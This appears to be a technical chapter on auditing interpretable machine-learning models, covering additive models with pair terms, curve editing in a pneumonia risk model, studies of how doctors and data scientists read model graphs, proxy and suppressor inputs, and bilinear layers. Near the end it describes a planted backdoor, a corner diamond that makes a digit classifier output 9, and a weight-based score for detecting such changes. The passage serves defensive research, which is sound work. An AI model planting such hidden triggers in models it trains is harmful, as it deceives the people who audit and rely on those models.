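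The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Suppose 5% of these patients die after intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital records will predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma, compared with, say, 11% for all pneumonia patients. That prediction is accurate as long as hospitals treat them as before, but a hospital that sends them home because of it raises their risk to 20%.

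Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients received the same care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they could not see what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home as well. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could change the asthma weight by hand.

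Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M with ten pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma made the lower risk easy to see. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

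Readers caught the asthma term because its direction contradicted medical knowledge. People who knew how hospitals treated these patients supplied the explanation, since the graph contains nothing about treatment. A treatment effect that only weakens a real danger would be much harder to notice. If intensive treatment halved the extra risk from cancer, the graph would still show a higher risk for cancer patients, and a doctor would probably accept it.

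### Editing a curve without retraining

Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Whoever redraws the term has to decide how large the increase should be. They can't estimate it from the records, which contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such edits with a mouse. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, delete it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily. For a steady rise, the program finds the rising curve that changes the original least, giving more weight to values that many patients have. It recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit and records the edit with a time and a comment so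 that users can reverse it.

The team used GAM Changer on a model of the same pneumonia data. They deleted the effect of asthma and edited the curve for age. In the original curve, risk fell sharply after 100, so a centenarian had about the same predicted risk as someone 30 years younger. A few unusual patients may have caused the drop, or people who reach that age may be unusually robust. The doctor on the team did not want to withhold care on such weak evidence, so they kept the predicted risk from falling after 100. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and changed two correct predictions into false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. An editor who looks only at overall accuracy will therefore hardly ever notice a harmful change to a small group, and Wang and colleagues recommend checking accuracy among the affected patients too.

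In a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, the curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors often wait at that point to see whether medicine brings the fever down, so treatment comes too late to count in the model, and they flattened the dip. They also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably measurement errors, because the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that the opposite preference would be reasonable in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Such edits depend on values as well as medical facts, so the auditor needs written reasons for them.

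Editing one term leaves all the others unchanged, which can be an advantage over retraining. Suppose that asthma lowers the score by 1.0, wheezing has no effect of its own, and half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If the builder removes asthma from the inputs and retrains, wheezing will take over part of its effect and lower the score by roughly $1.0 \times (0.50 - 0.05) = 0.45$, so the dangerous pattern remains in the wheezing term. Deleting the asthma term by hand keeps the effect of wheezing at zero.

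When two terms offset each other, editing one of them distorts the model's output. The earlier model computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$ from rooms and bedrooms, which have the same standardised value in every house in the data. An editor who thinks bedrooms should not lower the price may delete the second term. The model then outputs $3x_1$ instead of $x_1$ for every house in the data. Retraining without bedrooms would have given $x_1$.

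Pair terms add a further complication, because the result of deleting a curve depends on how the builder divided the function between curves and heatmaps. In the loan model, deleting the late-payment curve changes the effect of a late payment on the score as follows:

| | Low credit use | High credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Curve deleted from the original model | 0 | +1.0 |
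| Curve deleted from the purified model | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original and purified models make identical predictions, but the same edit affects them differently. In the edited purified model, a late payment lowers the predicted risk of borrowers with low credit use. To remove an input's influence completely, the editor must also delete every pair term that contains it.

GAM Changer has a panel that shows how the people affected by an edit differ from everyone else. For the edit to the age curve, the panel showed that they were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. GAM Changer does not calculate how the other curves would change if the model were refitted, but an auditor can find out by retraining the other terms with the edited one held fixed. If the other curves move a lot, they were probably offsetting the old version of the edited curve or are now compensating for the edit.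 In the asthma example, the auditor should keep the wheezing term at zero, since refitting it would bring back the pattern that the editor removed.

### What readers notice and what they miss

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve hospital doctors to review graphs from a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care. The researchers chose eight of the model's 68 graphs, four curves and four heatmaps. Four of these graphs agreed with medical knowledge and the other four did not. After a ten-minute video, the doctors read values off each graph, judged whether statements about it were true and decided whether to keep the graph in the model.

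The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Guessing alone would get about half right, so 83% is what someone would score on average by knowing 66% of the answers and guessing the rest. The doctors did about equally well on curves and heatmaps, and typically said they were certain they understood the graphs. But they agreed about which graphs to keep no more than chance would predict, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept most graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. Writing "a doctor approved the terms" in an audit report therefore tells readers little without an explanation of how the doctor decided.

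Data scientists disagree in similar ways. Wang and colleagues gave seven of them a model of loan repayment, in which the score for repaying rose and then fell as the borrower's debt increased. Five thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed it anyway, one explaining that "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another wanted to ask finance experts first.

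Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could find faults in a model when the researchers had planted them. Eleven participants explored a model that predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000 a year. Six used the graphs of a GAM, and five used SHAP, a program that divides the credit for each prediction of an opaque model among the inputs. The researchers asked questions that pointed to the faulty inputs. Even so, participants missed most of the faults:

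| Fault | How many of 11 noticed |
|---|---|
| The records dated from 1994, so the model may not suit current data | 10 |
| For 10% of high earners, the researchers had replaced the age with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but most participants did not trace it to the data. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing suspicious features, and some did so even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants did this less often.

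Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. People could predict the output of a visible model with few inputs more easily. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and those who saw its workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to process. The result may not apply fully to an auditor who reviews the terms before deployment, because the participants judged individual predictions and an auditor has more time. It is still a reason not to rely on the staff who use the model every day to catch its errors.

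Experts do not always read a model's plots more accurately than novices. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model with SHAP plots. On ten questions about the model, the novices got 81% right and the experts 74%, although both groups were very confident. With only 23 participants, the gap could easily be due to chance, but Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to working style. The novices studied every plot, while the experts skimmed the ones they considered relevant. For an audit, this suggests giving readers a checklist that covers every term.

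Naqvi and colleagues also had to change how they recruited participants, because most of the people interviewed in a first round knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Auditors may likewise find that a language model wrote part of an expert's review.

An auditor who gives the graphs to a language model can test the language model with planted faults, as Kaur and colleagues tested people. A language model can receive every curve as a table of numbers, so it can check bands that are too narrow to see on a screen. The asthma example would be a poor test because it may be in the language model's training data. A better test would use newly invented faults, mixed with faultless terms to measure false alarms. The language model will still need information about how the hospital treated its patients, which the tables do not contain.

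### The number and shape of the graphs

The doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study complained most often about heatmaps with faint colours and no clear borders, and about risks that jumped up and down with small changes in an input. Some bands were too narrow to find with the cursor. The risks often made no intuitive sense at extreme values, where there were few patients. The log-odds scale can also be an obstacle, because people rarely think in those terms. In a user study with 36 participants, *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* found that its alternative to logistic models was easier to interpret.

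Keeping the number of graphs small reduced accuracy. A model with 714 inputs reached an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.850 for the version the doctors reviewed, which had 34 inputs and 34 pair terms. Nearly all of the loss came from using fewer inputs. With 34 inputs and every pair available, the AUC was 0.852, so dropping 527 of the 561 heatmaps lowered it by only 0.002.

Some models have too many terms for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score at a time. One high-risk patient's score came largely from 40 earlier hospital stays, and another's from drugs used in chemotherapy. Sorting the terms this way makes a single prediction easy to follow, but an auditor who reads only the top terms for a few patients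 will miss a harmful term that affects someone else.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) restricts the shape of the graphs. A bivariate additive model (BAM) is a sum of pair terms, each a single smooth hill or valley with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe each term completely: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle and its width in four directions. A heatmap with 32 bands for each input would need 1,024 numbers, one per cell.

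In a BAM that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the first of three terms is a hill centred on women in first class. The second lowers the predicted survival of older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. These are the results for BAMs with 15 terms on two larger datasets, compared with explainable boosting machines with and without pair terms:

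| Dataset (root mean squared error) | No pair terms | BAM | Free-form pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Californian house prices | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |

On the bicycle data, BAM recovered about two thirds of the benefit of pair terms. It did worse than a model with no pair terms on the house prices, and slightly worse on three of the other four datasets, so the simple shapes do reduce performance.

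A reader still has to add the terms together, because two of the three Titanic terms contain the passenger's sex. Each hill also combines single-input effects with an interaction. The hill for first-class women raises the average for all women and for all first-class passengers, so its height doesn't measure how strongly sex and class interact. Purification would separate these effects, but the purified terms would no longer be simple hills. The result of training also depends on the random starting point. Koike trained each model ten times, kept the one that fitted best, and left to future work whether different sets of hills could fit equally well. Koike compared the graphs by eye and did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with them. A questionnaire like the one Hegselmann and colleagues used might test this.

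### One input that contains several facts

A perfectly drawn curve can still mislead if its input combines several facts. Suppose a hospital records each patient's diagnosis as one of four codes, and the model has a single-input term for the code:

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0 | +1.0 |
| Condition B | +0.5 | +3.0 |

Severity adds 1.0 to the score for condition A and 2.5 for condition B, so condition and severity interact, with a four-point difference of $3.0 - 0.5 - 1.0 + 0 = 1.5$. But the model receives both as one input with four values, and its list of pair terms is empty. Swapping the codes of two patients exchanges condition and severity together, so the test for additivity can't detect the interaction either. An auditor who has the codebook can see the interaction by arranging the four values in a table like this one.

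The pneumonia data contained less obvious mixtures, such as the input for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure. Its value was 0 for most patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The risk curve was low at 0, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. The input therefore combines a laboratory result with a doctor's judgement. If the hospital started testing everyone, healthy patients would move from 0 to their true values, and their predicted risk could change without any change in their health or the model.

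The curve for heart rate looked strange for the same reason. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, and seemed to be the same at all rates from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range because staff had entered all such rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. The odd shape prompted a check of the data, but a smoother curve might have hidden the gap.

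Inputs can also overlap. Hegselmann and colleagues' model included both a patient's total on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and the separate scores that add up to it. Each had its own curve, so a change in one score also changed the total and affected the prediction through two curves. A reader has to interpret such curves together, which loses much of the benefit of having separate terms.

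### Inputs that stand in for something else

A model without an input for ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently if another input, called a *proxy*, reveals who belongs to them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as possible examples. A postcode can also indicate income. If the model gives especially low scores to postcodes that are both poor and mostly inhabited by one ethnic group, its postcode curve contains an interaction between income and ethnicity. The model's list of terms cannot show this interaction because neither income nor ethnicity is an input.

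Companies often look for proxies by calculating an average measure such as a correlation. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, argues that this misses inputs that reveal group membership only at certain values. The alternative is to divide the input's values into regions and find the one with the highest share of group members. The test flags the input if that share reaches the threshold

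$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants. $B$ is the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. A fixed threshold of 95% would require $B = 19$ for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Fixing $B$ at 19 instead gives the smaller group a threshold of 37%.

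Suppose that 3% of a lender's applicants belong to a minority, and that in one postcode, home to 1% of applicants, the share is 40%. The test flags postcode as a proxy. But only 13% of minority applicants live there, and knowing whether applicants live there explains less than 5% of the variance in group membership, so an average measure could easily miss it. Because the model is additive, the auditor can then look up how much it adds or subtracts for that postcode.

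Several inputs together can also reveal a person's group, even when none does alone. Sharma's test examines one input at a time, so it misses these combinations. To find them, an auditor can train a separate model to predict group membership from all the inputs. This requires data on who belongs to the group, which lenders often have to estimate from names and addresses.

Sharma also proposes a way to keep using a flagged input, but it conflicts with the additive form. A second model, either a neural network or a set of boosted trees, calculates a correction from the applicant's other inputs, and the lender adds this correction to the flagged input. If the lending model is a GAM, its curve for "postcode" or "credit history" then depends on all the inputs used in the correction, which can introduce interactions of any order. For credit history, a simpler remedy is to cap the value, which then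 still depends on only one recorded fact. A history of 40 years reveals that a borrower is fairly old, so the lender could count every history longer than, say, 15 years as 15.

### Inputs that cancel noise

Some inputs improve a model although they have no relationship with the outcome. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on how far a patient's blood pressure exceeds the normal level for their age, and age itself has no effect on the risk. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses a similar case to illustrate how a suppressor removes irrelevant variation from another input. Take two patients:

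| | Blood pressure | Normal for their age | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-year-old | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| 30-year-old | 135 | 115 | 20 |

The younger patient has the lower blood pressure but the higher risk. A good model must subtract the normal blood pressure for the patient's age, so its curve for age will slope downwards. A reader could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease, although old and young patients in the data have it equally often.

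*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general form. Let $s$ be the signal that determines the outcome and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and suppose the model receives

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model can recover the signal exactly as $x_1 - x_2$. The two weights are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. Deleting the second term would leave a score of $s + d$. In the medical example, removing the suspicious age curve would make the predicted risk start rising with age. Common measures of importance do not identify the suppressor either. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that one of them, which shuffles an input's values and records the drop in accuracy, assigns importance to $x_2$ whenever the two inputs are positively correlated.

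Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a different way to draw the curves, called PatternGAM. It builds on a measure for linear models, the *activation pattern*, which divides the covariance between an input and the model's output by the variance of the output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has variance 1, then

$$a_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(s+d,\, s)}{\text{Var}(s)} = 1, \qquad a_2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(d,\, s)}{\text{Var}(s)} = 0$$

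so the suppressor gets no credit. For a GAM, PatternGAM takes each fitted curve $f_i$ separately and uses it alone to predict the outcome. It then multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient $b_i$ and adds a constant. In the example, the outcome is $s$ and the second curve is $-x_2$, which predicts nothing, so $b_2 = 0$ and the new curve is flat. The first curve gets a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because half of the variation in $x_1$ is noise.

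Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM identified the informative inputs significantly better than popular attribution methods and ordinary GAM curves did on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images whose informative pixels are known. They also applied it to the COMPAS data and to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. In a model predicting deaths from MIMIC-IV, they distinguish three kinds of input that ordinary curves would misrepresent. The first is a suppressor with no relationship to mortality. The second is related to mortality, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. The third predicts mortality by itself, but the model doesn't use it because other inputs contain the same information.

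PatternGAM describes how each input relates to the outcome in the data, so an auditor should not use it to describe what the model does. Its curve for $x_2$ is flat, but raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed still lowers the score by 1. If a clinic recorded some ages incorrectly, those patients' scores would be wrong, which the original curve shows but the PatternGAM curve does not. PatternGAM would also have left the asthma term unchanged, because patients with asthma died less often in the data.

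### What a clean graph establishes

Suppose an auditor has confirmed the form of a model and finds nothing odd in its graphs. The graphs then support definite statements about the score, and related statements about people need further information:

| In the model | What follows about the score | What the auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity is not an input, directly or through preprocessing | Changing only the record of a person's ethnicity leaves the score the same | Group membership data, to find proxies and compare outcomes |
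| A curve rises steadily, and its input is in no pair term | A higher value never lowers the score if the other inputs stay fixed | Knowledge of past treatment and of related inputs, to explain the rise |
| Two inputs share no pair term | The effect of one recorded value on the score does not depend on the other | The codebook, to see whether either input combines several facts |

To collect this information, the auditor can ask the data's owner to write down who records each input and when, which decisions staff have already made by then, and what a blank or a zero means. The question about decisions matters most when the model will influence those same decisions. In the pneumonia study, the owner would have answered that the records described patients after hospitals had chosen their treatment. A reviewer could then have questioned every term that treatment might have changed, including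 those whose curves looked reasonable.

Experts can also sketch the curve they expect before they see the fitted one. If they see the fitted curve first, they may invent a reason for whatever shape it has. A difference between the two curves does not show which is wrong, but it gives the auditor a specific question to investigate.

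## What happens when additive or pairwise layers are stacked

The guarantees described so far require every term to take original inputs, such as an age or a late payment. Deep networks pass each layer's outputs to the next. If every layer is a sum of single-input curves, an auditor can still draw every curve. But the curves in the second layer take values that already mix several inputs, so the network as a whole may contain interactions of any order.

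### Two additive layers make a product

Suppose the first layer computes the sums $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$, and the second computes $u^2/4 - v^2/4$. Each layer is additive in the values it receives, but together they compute

$$\frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4} = xy$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, the sums are 8 and −2, and the output is $16 - 1 = 15$. An auditor who plotted every function in the network would see four straight lines and two parabolas, but no pair term. The four-point difference for the cases (3, 5) and (1, 2) is 6, the same as when the product is written as $xy$.

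Two layers are also enough for much larger combinations. For example, suppose a machine with 50 valves fails whenever an odd number of them are open. The first layer adds 1 for each open valve, and the second applies a zigzag curve that is +1 at odd totals and −1 at even ones. These 51 curves compute an interaction of order 50, and they are much easier to understand than any list of terms because the value between the layers is just the number of open valves. In a trained network, a value between layers is more likely to be something like a bit of the age curve plus a bit of the income curve, which nobody has a name for.

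An auditor should look for places where the network applies a nonlinear function to a value that depends on more than one original input, because this can add interactions. A link function or a cutoff does this once, at the end of the network. Depth alone does not add interactions. The small networks inside a NAM have several layers, but each network receives only one input. Linear layers after an additive layer do not add interactions either.

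### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

In the 1950s, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that two additive layers can represent every continuous function. *KAGNNs* (2024), which applies the idea to data about graphs, gives the formula for a function of $d$ inputs that each lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2d+1} \Phi_i\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_{ij}(x_j)\right)$$

Every $\Phi_i$ and $\phi_{ij}$ is a function of a single number. With 50 inputs, the formula has 5,050 inner curves and 101 outer ones. Knowing that a network consists only of single-input curves and additions therefore doesn't rule out any continuous function, including one with a fifty-way interaction.

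For a given number of inputs, one fixed set of inner curves works for every continuous function $f$, and only the outer curves change. An auditor who compared a harmless model with a dangerous one, both written in this form, could find the same 5,050 inner curves in both. The inner curves are also very irregular in the known constructions, and the theorem becomes false if all the functions must have continuous derivatives. The theorem therefore shows what stacked curves can represent in principle, but not whether anyone could train or read them.

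Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, use smoother curves and usually more layers. In the notation of *KAN/H* (2025), unit $j$ of layer $l+1$ computes

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_{i} \xi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

where each $\xi$ is a trainable curve, typically a spline plus a fixed function. A KAN with one layer is therefore a GAM, and the whole audit applies to it. A KAN with 50 inputs, 20 middle units and one output has 1,020 curves. The first 1,000 have an original input on the horizontal axis, and the last 20 have a sum of 50 functions there.

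Gao and colleagues consider the visible curves an advantage and add that researchers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and replace its curves with a short formula. If a small KAN reduces exactly to $xy$, the auditor can read the interaction in the formula. But their survey cites evidence that KANs often take more computation, train less stably and perform worse than standard networks as the model or the number of inputs grows. Short formulas are therefore available mostly in small cases.

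### Bilinear layers

Another proposal makes the pairwise interactions explicit instead of the curves. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, recommended replacing a standard component of language models with a *bilinear layer*. This layer applies two weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

One entry of the output is a product of two weighted sums, and multiplying it out gives

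$$g_a(x) = \Big(\sum_i w_{ai}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{aj}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}v_{aj}\,x_ix_j$$

Each pair's coefficient is a product of two stored weights. In a standard ReLU layer, all the inputs together determine whether a unit is on. Sharkey argues that one input's contribution to such a layer therefore cannot be split into a sum of pairwise effects.

A model with a single bilinear layer on the original inputs is a GA2M in which every pair term is a multiple of $x_ix_j$. Without biases, it contains only products and squares of the inputs. Appending a constant input of 1 adds the linear terms and the intercept.

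The list of pairs can still be very long, so researchers reorganise it with an *eigendecomposition*. Take one output with $w = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$:

$$(2x_1 + x_2)(x_1 + 2x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$$

Splitting the 5 evenly between $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ gives the symmetric matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 4.5 and −0.5. The output is the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared length of the input along its direction:

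$$4.5\,\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} - 0.5\,\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}$$

For $x = (1, 0)$ this is $2.25 - 0.25 = 2$, matching the original formula. The two inputs still interact because each direction contains both of them, even though the directions do not interact with each other. For the plain product $x_1x_2$, the same procedure gives eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 and reproduces the identity with two squares from the start of this section.

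The eigenvalues also bound the output between −0.5 and 4.5 for every input with $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$, even if the data contain nothing like that input. Dropping the smaller eigenvalue to simplify the explanation introduces an error of at most 0.5 in that region. The error can be larger outside it. At $(1, -1)$, for example, the true output is −1 and the simplified version gives 0.

### What the weights revealed in trained models

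In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this method to image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, they computed the matrix $Q$ for each digit's score and drew its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

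The eigenvectors also exposed a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely have revealed. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to construct a mask by hand, restricted to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. The mask caused the classifier to mistake other digits for the one they had chosen.

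In language models, the inputs to a bilinear layer are internal values without names. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite these values as a small number of active features, which people can try to interpret. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. It activates when a feature for words like "not" occurs with one that promotes negative words, but either alone has little effect. This AND appears directly in the layer's weights. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked the example.

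A broader test covered three language models, the largest with 16 layers and 335 million parameters. For most features, an approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation when the feature was active. This approximation is useful, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. Training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality changed much less. Pearce and colleagues list the reliance on autoencoders as a limitation because it makes the features depend on a dataset, even though the layer's weights do not.

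### The price of using them

Most current language models use *gated* layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through a curve. Removing the curve makes the layer bilinear and raises the loss only slightly. In Pearce and colleagues' small language models, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 after the same amount of data, compared with 1.321 for the usual gated version, and the difference almost disappeared when both had the same training time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters and also replaced attention, the operation that combines information from different words, with a bilinear version. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of differences in parameter counts and software, Riggs estimates that the fully bilinear model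 could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

A model with bilinear layers does not have to be trained from scratch, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that it does because gated layers remain the default. Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually flattening the curve in its gates during further training on 400 million words and word fragments. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted model with the same extra training. However, the converted model is a new model, so auditing it reveals little about the original.

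### How order grows with depth

Suppose one bilinear layer computes $h_1 = x_1x_2$ and $h_2 = x_3x_4$, and the next layer multiplies them. The output is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, a four-way interaction, although each layer multiplies only pairs of its inputs. Each further layer can double the degree. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that $L$ bilinear layers with a constant input can express polynomials of degree up to $2^L$.

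For a model with 50 inputs and 50 units in each layer, this gives:

| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Possible products of the inputs | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,326 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 4 | 316,251 | 10,200 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.9 billion | 15,300 |
| 4 | 16 | 860 trillion | 20,400 |

(The products include the constant and powers such as $x_1^2x_2$.) The number of stored weights grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of possible terms grows far faster. With six layers the degree can reach 64, so a single term can contain all 50 inputs, and the model's form no longer limits how many inputs can interact. Attention raises the degree faster. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate that one bilinear attention layer has degree 5, so two in a row can reach 25.

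These are upper limits, and a trained network may stay well below them. Dooms and colleagues trained stacks of one to four bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs. Accuracy rose from 83.8% with one layer to 86.5% with four. ReLU networks of the same depth were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points better, although Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks. The three-layer model could have used terms of degree 8, but about 90% of the weight norm in its first two layers belonged to interactions with the constant. Those layers mostly added up patterns, and most of the multiplication happened in the last layer.

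An auditor could report that this model is close to pairwise, but not that it has no higher-order terms. The remaining 10% might matter a lot for a few unusual images.

### Can exact layers make up for a missing list of terms?

Sharkey anticipated the problem of scale and answered it with an analogy. A person can understand a program that has an enormous number of possible runs by reading its code, and researchers might similarly understand a huge number of features by understanding how the layers construct them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the related claim that explanations which reproduce every component must also reproduce the whole when they are combined as the network combines its components. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) adds that a part's behaviour in isolation doesn't determine its role in the whole, and recommends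 polynomials because the rules for combining them are explicit.

The reply is correct that every operation in a bilinear stack is visible and that anyone can trace how a particular product arises, which is much harder with ReLU layers. But this may not be enough to predict what a large stack will do. Every digital circuit also consists of simple gates with one or two inputs, and knowing what each gate does has never been enough to know what a large chip will do. The analogy with code has the same weakness, since people who can read every line of a program still miss its bugs.

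The claim about combining explanations also requires the explanations to be exact. People usually keep only the largest eigenvectors, and later layers can magnify the resulting error. If an explanation overstates every output of one layer by 10%, and each of the next three layers multiplies those values together in pairs, the error grows to 21%, then 46%, then 114%. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* allows researchers to require accuracy only on naturally occurring data. This makes short explanations easier to find, but they no longer have to be accurate on inputs unlike the data, and covering those inputs was a main reason for reading the weights.

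Dooms and colleagues' results count against reading the layers one at a time. When they decomposed each layer of the three-layer model separately, the connections between layers seemed to carry between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. A decomposition that accounted for the whole network found only 2 to 13, a simpler structure that the separate decompositions had missed. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions across layers that will be harder to interpret. In the discussion under the post, Riggs similarly concedes that expanding a bilinear language model into its terms of each order would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially.

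The better argument for bilinear stacks is that some questions about the whole network can be answered exactly without listing its terms. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute a similarity score between two such networks from their weights, layer by layer. The score is 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every possible input. A network that computes $x_1x_2$ directly and one that computes it with two squares would score 1, although their weights are very different.

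They tested the score on a classifier of house numbers with one bilinear layer. Partway through training, they began to label images with a small black diamond in the corner as 9. The trick worked on 96% of such images, and accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. For several measures of similarity, the team then calculated how sharply the versions of the model from before and after the change differed, where a higher number means a clearer split:

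| Measure | Split |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Similarity score, whole network | 0.24 |
| Similarity score, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but an auditor could do that only after learning about the diamond. The similarity score needed no images and pointed to the affected digit, but it required a version of the model from before the change. It would therefore suit an auditor who has approved one version and wants to know what an update altered, but not one who receives only the finished model.

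A score slightly below 1 is also hard to interpret. The score averages over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, so a change that affects very few of them may barely alter it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that their experiments detect changes better than they identify the components responsible. In their largest test, on a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, the score separated stages of training that other measures did not.

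## Auditing a language model whose output is a sum of concepts

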